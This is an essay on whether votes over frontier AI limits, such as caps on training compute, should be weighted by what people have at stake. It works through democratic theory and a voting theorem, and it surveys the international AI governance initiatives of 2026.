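# Weighting influence over frontier AI limits by what people have at stake

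## What the question is and who decides on AI limits now

Weighting by stakes gives people more power over a decision, for example through extra votes, when they have more to gain or lose from it. The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey defended this as a general principle of democracy in 2010. It matters for AI because a few companies in a few countries choose what to build, while most of the people who will be affected live elsewhere.

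In a hypothetical case, an international body has capped the computing power that any company may use to train an AI model, and its members must vote on whether to lift the cap. Country A has 40 million people. Its companies build the models, and its people expect higher incomes and better medicine from them. Country B has 10 million people, little money for AI services, and a power grid and banks that run on old software. Its people expect almost no benefit from more capable models, and they expect those models to make attacks on that software more effective.

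Suppose country A, with 40 million people, wants to lift a cap on frontier AI, and country B, with 10 million, wants to keep it. If each country has one vote, the result is a tie. If each person has one vote and votes with their compatriots, the cap is lifted by 40 million votes to 10 million. Now suppose that lifting the cap raises the well-being of each person in A by one unit and lowers that of each person in B by six. If votes are proportional to those amounts, B wins by 60 million votes to 40 million, and the cap stays. The difficulty is in estimating those amounts, which requires a unit of well-being and an assumption about what would happen otherwise.

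### Limits, stakes and votes

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a model that qualifies one year may not qualify the next. A *frontier AI limit* is a rule that caps or bans the training or release of such systems, or requires approval for it.

A limit can be a computing threshold, a rule that applies when training a model takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and its developer must then do extra testing and reporting. Lawmakers could also use a threshold to cap training, though the AI Act does not. The rule is easy to apply because developers can calculate the number of operations before training begins. But two models trained with the same number of operations can differ widely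 in what they can do.

A capability threshold depends on what the model can do, for example whether it can break into a well-defended computer network without human help. Someone has to test for that, usually after the model has been built. Under a rule of prior approval, a developer may not train or release a model until an authority permits it. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, called for such a rule on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. Under this proposal, every country would license AI companies before they develop a system and before they release it. Aguirre also called for an outright halt to some work, above all on AI that improves itself.

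Lawmakers can combine these forms, for instance by requiring approval only above a computing threshold. The form changes what people vote on. Setting a threshold takes one vote on a number, which then applies to every developer. Prior approval takes a new decision for each model, and the people with the most to lose may differ from one model to the next.

A person's *stake* in a decision is how much difference it makes to their interests, whether they stand to gain or lose. *Voting weight* is the number of votes a voter casts, while *voting power* is how often those votes can change the result. If one member has 49 votes and the only other member has 51, the first has nearly half the weight but no power under simple majority rule.

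Who gets a say is a separate question from how much say they get. The *all-affected principle* addresses the first question. It holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, so the people of B should have a vote even though they build no AI. But a body could give B one vote in a thousand and still satisfy the principle as stated. Equal votes don't guarantee inclusion either, since a body could split them evenly between two states and exclude all the others. Most public argument about AI governance is about which governments and companies get a say. A rule that weights votes by stakes must also settle how much say each participant gets.

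### Who decides at the end of 2026

AI companies currently decide what limits to place on their models, within the laws of their home countries. No international body can order them to stop training a model. A *developer state*, one whose companies or agencies build frontier AI, can restrict how those models are trained and used. Other governments can regulate what enters their own markets, but they have little control over what a foreign company trains or how it uses the model internally.

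In the United States the government has largely left the decision where it was. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. ("Super intelligence" is the term that Trump has told federal agencies to use for AI.) The accord is voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up:

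- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release
- an internal team that checks that those controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems

None of these layers sets a cap or gives anyone outside the company the power of approval. The auditor can find faults, but the board committee is responsible for fixing them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The signatories left open the possibility of making the measures law. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*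 (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also spoke of a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools but named no members.

The accord gives a formal say to the companies that signed it and, within them, to their boards. It gives none to Congress, other governments or the public. The Straits Times also reports a nationwide Reuters/Ipsos poll from the middle of that month, in which 55% of respondents thought it would be good to slow AI development and 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The poll measured Americans' views rather than what they have at stake, and it didn't cover people in other countries.

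Companies could go further and agree on real limits among themselves. For instance, they might set a capability threshold, which is how capable a model may become before its developer has to show adequate safeguards. People outside the companies would still have no formal say in setting it.

Elsewhere governments have worked mainly through joint statements. The broadest came on 21 September 2026, when the president of Finland, Alexander Stubb, and the prime minister of Norway, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its signatories ask companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluation. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask the members of the United Nations to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards,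 enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Convening states would give an institution much less power than deciding for them, and the signatories do not propose a voting rule.

At the launch 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined, by the count in the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Finland signed twice, through its president and its prime minister, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The other countries are:

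- in Europe, Norway, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands and Spain
- elsewhere, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates

The countries that did not sign matter more for any actual limit than those that did. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed a day later. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was then planning a separate global agreement under the UK's coming presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Leaders of other countries may still endorse the Call. Companies were not signatories, although the first request is addressed to them. Signing also gives a government no authority over companies abroad.

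Three of the absent governments did sign a second text, the Paris Declaration, and this time companies signed alongside states. It came out of a meeting that French President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), from the day after the meeting, lists six countries and ten companies, adding Sakana AI. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta, though the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies that signed in both Washington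 and Paris.

The developers who signed in Paris promised to build mechanisms for shutting a model down, even during training and internal use, but the text doesn't specify the level of risk at which they must use them. It also leaves safety standards to "competent national authorities", so each state still decides on limits and, in practice, the decision lies mainly with the developer's home state. In the same text, policy makers recognise a need for legal frameworks that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including harm that crosses borders. Such frameworks could let the people of country B claim compensation after an attack on their power grid, but would not give them a vote beforehand on the model that made the attack possible.

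China has instead founded a membership organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement establishing it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), the founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) also lists Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan, among others. Kazakhstan later joined the Finnish and Norwegian call as well. Representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

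Many of these countries appear in neither the September call nor the Paris Declaration, so WAICO may be the closest they have to a say in AI limits. It is hard to tell how much influence membership gives them. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that upholds "extensive consultation", but this does not establish how votes are shared. AsiaOne reports where the organisation is based and its membership by region, but gives no voting rule. The organisation's declared purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance, which does not amount to a power to cap training. States outside it have no formal say in it, including the United States, where all six companies in the White House accord are based.

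The United Nations comes closest to including everyone. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where all member states may speak, along with companies, researchers and civil society groups. In a timeline of its AI work, the UN traces the mandate to two 2024 agreements, the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact. The General Assembly created the Dialogue in August 2025, along with a scientific panel that assesses evidence but does not make policy. Governments and companies can make their case at the Dialogue, but it has no power to set limits or bind developers.

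Companies have also addressed the UN Security Council, though they have no vote there. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, briefed it with Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face on 23 September 2026, as Aguirre notes, the day after Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The Council's fifteen members can bind every state, but five of them, including the United States and China, can each veto a resolution. In the General Assembly, each of the 193 members has one vote whatever its population, so Tuvalu, with about ten thousand people, counts for as much as India. Under this rule, country A and country B tie. The Assembly's resolutions on such matters are recommendations, which a developer state may ignore.

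## The principle of power in proportion to stakes

In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey proposed this rule: "Power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes." Equal votes, whether for states or for people, don't reflect differences in stakes.

They use "power" to mean formal influence over a decision, such as a vote, a veto or a right to leave. They use a person's "interests" to mean how well her life goes, which involves more than money or strength of feeling. Someone who detests AI but would live much the same life with or without the cap would get very few votes. A kidney patient in country B whose dialysis stops when the electricity goes out would get many, even if she had never thought about AI.

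Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue for the principle from equal respect, from autonomy and from the quality of the decisions it leads to.

### Equal votes, local government and individual rights

When everyone has about the same stake in a decision, allocating votes in proportion to stakes gives everyone an equal vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think stakes are roughly equal in national elections, in which citizens choose a government that will decide on taxes, schools, policing and much else. They object to equal votes only where stakes clearly differ.

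The principle also determines who may vote, since it gives power to everyone with a stake and to no one else. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that every election so far has had unequal weights, because everyone outside the group allowed to vote had a weight of zero. If country A's parliament voted on the cap, each person in B would have a weight of zero, although the cap matters six times as much to them as to each person in A.

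They cite local government as support. If democracy meant equal power for all, they argue, everyone in the world would vote on every important decision, including those that affect a single town. In practice, residents, who have the most at stake, decide most of these local matters themselves. But a town council may also know local conditions better or act faster, which weakens this evidence. The authors concede in a footnote that the usual case for local decisions rests partly on which body can handle an issue best.

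They explain individual rights in the same way. Only the person has a stake in what she thinks or whether someone beats her, so she should have all the power over both. Her freedom has limits where her conduct affects other people, as when she pollutes.

But other people often do have something at stake in a private choice. In *Democracy and the Common Good*, Berndt Rasmussen (2013) discusses the philosopher Robert Nozick's case of a woman deciding whether to marry one of her suitors. If he has more to gain than she has to lose, voting in proportion to stakes would force her to marry him. Berndt Rasmussen suggests disregarding his stake wherever counting it would threaten her autonomy. This gives the correct answer, but only by building her right to refuse into the definition of a stake.

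An AI company could not use this account of rights to keep decisions about training to itself. On Brighouse and Fleurbaey's view, a group may decide alone only where nobody else has a stake, and people abroad have a stake in a model that helps attackers shut down their power grids. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also apply the principle to decisions inside private firms. The people of B cannot escape an attack on their grid by refusing to buy the company's product, so they lack the power that Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept customers have, to some degree, when they can leave in a well-functioning market.

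### Respect and autonomy

The usual defence of one person, one vote starts from the premise that citizens owe each other equal respect. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that premise but deny that it justifies equal votes when stakes differ greatly. Under equal votes, the people of A can lift the cap even if each of them gains little and each person in B loses much more. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think it disrespectful to subject people to the will of others who have much less at stake. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, also derive proportional influence from moral equality. They call it a more natural reading of the all-affected principle than equal votes, though harder to put into practice.

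*Global Democracy* (Oxford University Press, 2019), a case study for a politics textbook, similarly argues that an equal say is unfair when a decision affects one person much more than another, unless other issues on the agenda make up the difference. So equal votes can be fair over a whole set of decisions even if they are unfair on each one. If an AI body decides only on caps, and the people of B always have more at stake in caps, nothing makes up the difference. If it also runs a fund that pays for access to AI, and the people of A have more at stake in the size of that fund, equal votes over both might be fair.

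Others think that respect depends on people's standing with one another. The philosopher Niko Kolodny defends democracy through a principle of equal influence. Bistagnino (2025), in *Rescuing Democratic Representation From Equal Influence*, connects this principle with avoiding relations of inferiority. If we start from Kolodny's principle, a gap of six votes to one could be demeaning even if stakes justify it. Weights that change from one decision to the next should do less of this harm than permanent ranks, but the gap would last if the same populations were the most exposed every time. *Having Enough of a Say* (2025) proposes another rival to proportionality, the view that it matters only that everyone has enough influence.

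One worry is that weighting votes by stakes would favor the rich. Fung and Gray recall that the political scientist Robert Dahl asked whether people who pay more tax should have more say. Investors in AI companies could make the same claim if a cap put billions of their dollars at risk. Brighouse and Fleurbaey address this worry by defining interests so that losing a billion dollars may count for less than a month without electricity, if the loss changes an investor's life less than the outage changes a shopkeeper's. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, likewise see no necessary link between the money at stake and the strength of an interest. But they accept that some rich people would sometimes have more influence than some poor people, because a decision affects more of their interests.

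The argument from autonomy starts with the idea that people have more control over their lives if they alone decide matters that concern only them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey extend this to shared matters, arguing that people control their own lives better when those with the most at stake have the most power. If everyone had equal power over everything, they would have equal autonomy, but not much of it, because the community would run everybody's affairs.

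Angell and Huseby accept this argument and illustrate it with three people and three decisions. Each decision affects a different person immensely and the other two slightly, and those two oppose what that person wants. Suppose the person most affected has ten units at stake and the others have one each. With equal votes, each person loses by two to one on the decision that matters most to them. If votes are proportional to stakes, each person wins that decision by ten to two but loses the two minor decisions they would have won with equal votes.

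A cap on AI is harder to divide because it applies to everyone at once, so a vote that gives the people of B more control gives the people of A less. In an electorate of 50 million, a resident of B with six votes instead of one still has almost no chance of deciding the result. Weighting gives B's people more influence as a group, which helps them individually only to the extent that they want the same thing.

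### The theorem

The argument from outcomes is more exact. Brighouse and Fleurbaey judge outcomes by a *prioritarian* standard, which gives a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is. Let I(x) measure how well a person's interests fare under option x, and let f convert that measure into moral value. The function f is concave, so each further unit of I(x) adds less moral value than the one before. The best option has the largest sum of f(I(x)) over all voters.

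In a vote between options x and y, each person's weight is |f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|, the absolute difference in the two options' value for her. Suppose f is the square root. Someone whose interests would rise from 100 to 121 gets one vote, because the square roots are 10 and 11. Someone whose interests would fall from 9 to 4 also gets one vote, because the square roots are 3 and 2. They have the same weight, although the richer person has 21 units at stake and the poorer person only 5.

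The theorem is that if everyone votes for the option that serves her interests better, weighted majority rule ranks the options by the sum of f(I). To prove it, write S(x) for that sum under option x. The people who are better off with x vote for x, and the rest with a stake vote for y. Therefore:

- votes for x = the sum of f(I(x)) − f(I(y)) over those who are better off with x
- votes for y = the sum of f(I(y)) − f(I(x)) over those who are better off with y
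- votes for x minus votes for y = the sum of f(I(x)) − f(I(y)) over everyone = S(x) − S(y)

So x beats y exactly when S(x) is larger than S(y).

An example with f(I) = I shows how this differs from simple majority rule. Three voters choose among options A, B and C, which are unrelated to the two countries. Their interests are as follows.

| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
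| Voter 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Voter 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 11 | 7 | 4 |

With one vote each, voters 1 and 3 choose A over B, voters 1 and 2 choose B over C, and voters 2 and 3 choose C over A. So whichever option the group picks, two of the three voters prefer another. This cycle does not occur when the votes are weighted.

| Pair | One vote each | Weighted votes | Difference in sums |
|---|---|---|---|
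| A and B | A wins 2 to 1 | A wins 7 to 3 | 11 − 7 = 4 |
| B and C | B wins 2 to 1 | B wins 5 to 2 | 7 − 4 = 3 |
| A and C | C wins 2 to 1 | A wins 10 to 3 | 11 − 4 = 7 |

In the vote between A and B, for instance, voter 1 has six votes, voter 2 has three and voter 3 has one. The winning margin on each pair equals the difference between the two options' sums. Because the sums are ordinary numbers, the pairwise results cannot form a cycle.

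One drawback of the example is that voter 1 casts more than half of the votes on every pair, so the other two voters can't affect the outcome. Brighouse and Fleurbaey know that voting power can differ sharply from voting weight, but they reply that the theorem concerns weights and that the difference matters little in large electorates. It could still matter a great deal in a body of a few dozen states.

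The proof needs f to rise with I, so that a person who is better off with x also adds more value under x, but it does not need f to be concave. Without concavity, the rule still picks the option with the largest sum, as in the example. The theorem therefore gives no reason to favour people who are worse off. A designer who wants to favour them must defend that choice separately and then write it into the weights.

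Angell and Huseby oppose writing it in. They argue that people disagree about what justice requires, and that whoever sets the weights imposes one answer before anyone has voted. That would be a serious obstacle for an international body, because its members would have to agree on f before they could count a vote.

Angell and Huseby also object that someone slightly poorer than justice requires could outvote a person whose whole life depends on the result. This objection seems to rest on a misreading. They take a stake to be the distance between a person's present position and the one justice would give her, whereas the weight in the theorem is the difference between two options. Someone the decision barely affects therefore gets a low weight, unless f gives extreme priority to the worst off.

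### What the theorem assumes

Above all, the theorem assumes that different people's interests can be compared. Suppose a researcher overstated voter 1's stakes tenfold, and the true figures are 1, 0.4 and 0. Nobody's order of preference changes, and simple majority voting still produces a cycle. But the sums are now 2 for A, 3.4 for B and 4 for C, so weighted majority voting ranks the options in the opposite order. Brighouse and Fleurbaey acknowledge this dependence, describing the theorem as little more than another illustration of the known point that comparisons between people remove the paradoxes of voting. A body that weights votes on AI limits would need a way to make such comparisons across countries.

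The body would also need separate weights for each pair of options. Suppose one person from each country votes on whether to keep the cap, double it or abolish it, and we score how well each person would fare under each option. The scores for the person from B are 10, 9 and 0, because a moderately higher cap would hardly hurt her but having no cap would be a disaster. The scores for the person from A are 0, 5 and 6, because doubling the cap would give her most of what she wants. Doubling is best, with a total of 14 against 10 for keeping the cap and 6 for abolishing it. With separate weights, doubling wins by 5 to 1 against keeping the cap and by 9 to 1 against abolishing it. If the body instead gave each person one fixed weight, equal to the largest difference that any pair makes to her, the person from B would have 10 votes on everything and the person from A would have 6, so the cap would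 stay where it is.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey admit that working out separate weights for each pair of options may be tedious, since the number of pairs rises from three with three options to ten with five. They would accept an approximation, because they care most that power increases with stakes. The body does not need to know which option each person prefers, since the vote reveals that.

Even exact weights cannot produce a good result if the best option is missing from the ballot. Berndt Rasmussen imagines a small, influential group persuading everyone else that an option is not feasible. In the example above, companies that wanted no cap could insist that doubling the cap was unworkable. The vote would then be between keeping the cap and abolishing it. The cap would stay, with a sum of 10 instead of 14.

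The result also assumes that people vote for what serves them best. Berndt Rasmussen shows that it still holds if some of them vote for the common good instead, because they only add votes to the option with the larger sum. Loyalty to a smaller group is more dangerous. Suppose lifting the cap would leave a woman in B six units worse off, but she votes to lift it because her brother in A would gain one. Her six votes would go to the wrong side, and enough votes like hers would change the outcome.

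With AI, honest mistakes may be a larger problem, since few people can say how a more capable model would affect their lives. Berndt Rasmussen addresses such mistakes with the Condorcet jury theorem. According to the classical form of the theorem, a large group deciding by majority is nearly certain to choose correctly if each member judges independently and is somewhat more likely than not to be right. Weighted voting can have the same advantage, but independence is harder to achieve. All of one voter's votes go the same way, and people who rely on the same reports tend to make the same mistakes. If 20 delegates cast a billion votes between them, there are still at most 20 independent judgments.

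The theorem requires everyone with a stake to vote, so trustees would have to vote for young children and future people. Among those who can vote, low turnout can help when votes are equal. Brighouse and Fleurbaey describe a 40 per cent minority with a lot at stake that wins if enough of the other 60 per cent do not care enough to vote. Weighted votes already account for that indifference, so low turnout only distorts the totals.

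In a vote between two options, nobody can gain by voting against her own preference. With three or more options, according to Berndt Rasmussen, voters can trade votes across pairs, or vote insincerely on one pair to influence the final result. At best they produce a tie or a cycle, so they gain only if the rule for breaking it favours them. The theorem therefore no longer rules out cycles once voters act strategically, as states negotiating over several AI rules at once probably would.

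### Extra votes for expertise

Developer states might claim a larger share of the votes because they understand the technology best. The philosopher John Stuart Mill made a similar proposal in the nineteenth century to give educated people several votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject Mill's proposal. Technical knowledge makes someone better at judging whether a policy will achieve its aim, but it doesn't give her the right to speak for other people's interests, or make her understand those interests or want to advance them. An engineer may know better than anyone whether a safeguard will keep a model from breaking into a power company's network, but have no idea what a month without power would do to a family in country B.

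A developer state would therefore get votes for what its people stand to gain or lose, including the incomes and medicines that a cap might delay, but not for the skill of its laboratories. Its experts could still have a great deal of influence. Brighouse and Fleurbaey see nothing wrong with that if the experts give reasons and evidence in public and voters accept them after reflection. But they count reputation, even for technical expertise, as an illegitimate source of extra power, along with manipulation, bribes and threats. By that standard, a state may present its test results to the other members but may not ask them to defer to it because it leads the field. If it threatened to leave unless it received a veto, the others might have to give in, but they could not defend the veto as a fair share of power.

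Brighouse and Fleurbaey allow one exception. If all voters have the same interests and differ only in what they know, it may be acceptable to give the better informed more power. Baharad, Nitzan and Segal-Halevi (2022) explain why in *One person, one weight*. When independent decision-makers are looking for a correct answer, the group performs best if their votes are weighted by skill. Whether a safeguard works is a question with a correct answer, so an AI body could let a panel of specialists answer it, with more weight for those who have judged well before.

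Whether to lift the cap is a different question. Suppose both countries accept the specialists' estimate that lifting it would raise the yearly chance of a long blackout in B from 1 to 3 per cent. The people of A might still want to lift it and the people of B to keep it, and neither side would be making a technical mistake. A developer state has a better argument when the danger is a catastrophe that would hit everyone alike, since everyone has an interest in avoiding it. Even then, people could differ over how much risk to accept, because some would gain far more than others from taking it.

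Expert advice will also be hard to keep separate from power while developers control the evidence. Under the White House accord, outside auditors report to a committee of the company's board. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept the influence of experts only if people can weigh the reasons behind the advice, and voters in other countries cannot do so if they hear only the company's conclusions.

### Some form of world government

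Brighouse and Fleurbaey's reasoning about towns also applies on a global scale. If a decision belongs to the people it affects, and those people live all over the world, then people all over the world should have a vote. They remark in passing that the principle "cries out" for some kind of world government, because many issues now have worldwide consequences, but they do not say what such a government would look like. Since the principle applies to one decision at a time, a body that decided only on frontier AI limits would meet it for those limits, without also having to run schools or collect taxes.

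Oxford University Press' case study is sceptical of a global assembly in which each member represents the same number of people, even if the assembly has limited powers. One reason is that stakes differ too much between countries. World trade accounts for 10 to 15 per cent of the economy in some societies and for 60 to 70 per cent in others. Weighting votes by stakes would answer this objection. It does less about the danger that the same minorities would lose every time, because a minority would win only when it had more at stake in total than the majority.

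The case study's remaining objection is that few parties, unions or news organisations work across borders, so most people would have little help finding out what a global decision meant for them. This may be a worse problem for a weighted assembly than for an equal one, because a voter in B with six votes needs to know what the cap does at least as much as a voter in A with one.

Álvarez (2016) attributes to the philosopher Thomas Christiano the view that global democracy requires roughly equal stakes. Christiano would rely on agreements between states for now. In *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake* (2016), he hopes for much more centralised democratic institutions in the long run, perhaps a world federal state, but thinks it would be self-defeating to try for one now or even in the next couple of hundred years. He thinks the main obstacle is the enormous amount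 of information needed to unite so many states under one accountable system.

Stakes could still affect negotiations between states. Christiano argues that states should have equal bargaining power, or at least power in proportion to their populations and major stakes. He would let a state refuse an agreement if reasonable people could disagree about its merits, but not if the state only wanted to benefit from other states' restraint. His examples are poverty and climate change rather than AI. A similar case would be a developer state that stayed out of a cap so that its companies could overtake those that complied. On Christiano's view, the other states could pressure it to join.

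## Choosing a rule for weighting votes

A designer who accepts that stakes matter still has to choose a rule for handing out votes, and should first compare it with rules that ignore stakes. Philosophers have defended at least five:

- *Equal votes*: each person has one vote on every decision.
- *Enough say*: each person has at least a sufficient amount of influence, and differences above that level matter much less.
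- *Equal totals*: each person has the same total number of votes and spreads them over the decisions that affect her.
- *Separate weights*: on each decision, a person has votes in proportion to how much that decision affects her, whatever votes she has elsewhere.
- *Priority weights*: these work like separate weights, except that a given gain or loss brings more votes to someone who is worse off.

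Priority weights are the rule in Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem. Angell and Huseby defend separate weights. Goodin and Tanasoca proposed equal totals in *Double Voting* (2014). Andreas Bengtson and Lasse Nielsen defend enough say in *Having Enough of a Say*. Christiano is a leading defender of equal votes, at least within a state.

### Three people and three decisions

The table sets out Angell and Huseby's example of three people and three decisions, with the vote of the person most affected in bold.

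| | Proposal X | Proposal Y | Proposal Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | **Yes** | No | No |
| Voter 2 | No | **Yes** | No |
| Voter 3 | No | No | **Yes** |

Each voter again has ten units at stake in her own proposal and one in each of the others, so all three proposals fail under equal votes and pass under separate weights. They also pass under equal totals, because if each voter has 12 votes and spreads them according to her stakes, she puts ten on her own proposal and one on each of the others.

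Equal totals and separate weights give different results only when some people have more at stake overall than others. Suppose voter 1 has ten units at stake in every proposal and the other two voters' stakes stay the same. With separate weights, she wins all three votes, as X passes by 10 to 2 and Y and Z fail by 11 to 10. With equal totals, she can put only four of her 12 votes on each proposal. X still passes, by 4 to 2, but Y and Z now pass too, by 10 to 5. She loses on Y and Z although she has as much at stake in each as the person who wins.

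Whether that is fair may depend on who voter 1 is. Goodin and Tanasoca discuss someone who owns property in both Australia and the United States. They think she should vote in both countries but have no more votes in total than someone who owns property only in Australia. Voter 1 could instead be a poor farmer who faces drought, a trade dispute and attacks on her bank. Equal totals would then give her less influence over each danger than someone who faces only that danger.

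Angell and Huseby would give the farmer her full weight every time. They base that weight on how many of her interests a decision affects, how important those interests are to her and how much it affects them, but they exclude offensive interests, such as an interest in harming others. Her share of the votes is her share of the total effect on everyone. They find it hard to believe that a person should have the same say in a decision that threatens to ruin her life as in one that improves it imperceptibly. In the vote between countries A and B, their rule gives the same result as at the start of the report: B wins by 60 million votes to A's 40 million, and the cap stays.

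### Spreading an equal total

Goodin and Tanasoca start from the idea that everyone should have equal power over the world through voting. That makes dual citizenship a problem, because a dual citizen votes in two countries. Futility Closet's *Ballot Measures* (2015) illustrates this with an imaginary law that lets anyone born in Texas vote there for life. A Texan who moved to Pennsylvania could vote in both states, while a native Pennsylvanian could vote in only one.

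Equal power over the world also depends on how powerful each country is. Angell and Huseby imagine Albert, who votes in France, and Brita, who votes in Sweden. Both fall in love with Australians, so Australia's border rules now matter equally to them. Because France is more powerful than Sweden, keeping their total power equal would mean giving Albert a smaller vote in Australia than Brita. Angell and Huseby call this "resource fetishism". Votes are valuable because they help people control their own lives, and Albert would have less control over his.

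Goodin and Tanasoca compare having many interests to having expensive tastes, which other people need not pay for. Angell and Huseby answer that voting power is not scarce across decisions, so I lose nothing if you vote on something that does not affect me. That is a good answer for local matters, but it does not help with a worldwide cap on AI, where everyone's votes compete.

The rule works only if people also vote on other decisions. If the cap were the only decision, everyone would put all their votes on it, each person would have equal weight, and the cap would be lifted by four to one. Suppose the same body also decides how to spend a fund for access to AI, and each person has 12 votes for the year. If each person in B puts nine votes on the cap and each person in A puts two, B wins by 90 million to 80 million. A then decides how to spend the fund. To win on the cap, each person in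 B must put more than four times as many votes on it as each person in A.

Under this rule, nobody has to estimate anyone else's stakes, because people reveal them by how they divide their votes among the questions. Angell and Huseby accept that equal totals may be easier to run and less intrusive, but set these advantages aside because Goodin and Tanasoca were describing an ideal. A designer should give them more weight. But whoever controls the agenda can affect the result. If A's diplomats added five more questions that were vital to B, B's people would have fewer votes left for the cap.

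### Equal votes and equal standing

Equal votes require no measurement, but their defenders usually have a deeper reason for them. Christiano, in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, argues that a democratic assembly realises *public equality* by giving each person an equal say, so that people can see that their institutions treat them as equals. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, explains that this argument rests on people's interests in correcting for other people's biases, being at home in the world and having others treat them as moral equals.

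The point about bias applies to weighted voting because someone has to estimate the stakes. An official from A may honestly think that lifting the cap would lower each person's well-being in B by two units, when it would lower it by six. B would then have 20 million votes and lose. Equal votes don't depend on such estimates, although B loses under them as well.

Kolodny raises a related worry that unequal votes create relations of inferiority, which *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* also attributes to the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. On this view, having more power over common affairs than other people may be objectionable, however well one uses it. Bengtson and Nielsen add that giving some people one vote and others two easily conveys that those with one are "lesser citizens", which can damage their social status and self-respect.

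Some defenders of equal votes do not accept this kind of argument. Li (2022), in *Why Egalitarian Distributive Justice Needs Equal Suffrage*, notes that Ronald Dworkin and David Estlund justify equal votes on grounds other than equal moral standing. Steven Wall even thinks that extra votes of the kind Mill proposed are consistent with equal moral standing.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey refuse to weight ordinary adults' votes by moral competence, partly because a publicly acknowledged low moral status would hurt people. They therefore need to explain why giving someone a low weight for having little at stake would hurt less. They answer that equal respect can still be slight. For example, a national government that settled every local question by a nationwide vote would respect everyone equally but only a little.

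I think this answer works when people agree about what is at stake. Few of us feel demeaned when we cannot vote on a bypass around someone else's town. Our votes get a low weight because the road matters little to our lives, not because anyone doubts our judgement. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* also concludes that people can relate as equals under different weights, and that different weights are sometimes more just than equal ones.

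The answer is weaker when people dispute their stakes. Suppose a nurse in A believes that a more capable model would find a treatment for her son, but the body puts her stake at one unit. She may well feel insulted that strangers consider her possible loss small. Forecasts about AI will produce many such disputes. Averages make matters worse, because if everyone in B has six votes, a banker there with a private generator has six times the weight of a cleaner in A.

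But votes are only one source of power between the people of A and B. A already has the companies, the money and the models, so extra votes for B would reduce an existing inequality. Climate negotiations offer some evidence that formal openness is not enough. Sharman (2025), in *Recognising differentiated affectedness within a global demos*, found that the number of participants at the 2023 UN climate conference in Dubai increased competition for influence, which put many marginalised groups at a disadvantage. Sharman recommends proportionality as an ideal to work towards in these negotiations, but accepts that how much an issue affects someone is partly subjective.

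Christiano does not extend equal votes to decisions among states. He considers the usual egalitarian methods inappropriate there because states have very different stakes and "power ought to be proportionate to stakes".

Lefkowitz thinks that stakes in a global threat may be roughly equal. He is answering Laura Valentini, who wrote that people in Bangladesh have a greater stake in climate decisions than people in the United Kingdom. Like Lefkowitz, Valentini bases democracy on equal respect in *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?*, so they disagree more about stakes than about values. Lefkowitz argues that both populations have an equal long-term interest in limiting warming, even if they would choose different limits. By the same reasoning, the people of A and B have an equal interest in safe AI and disagree only about the cap.

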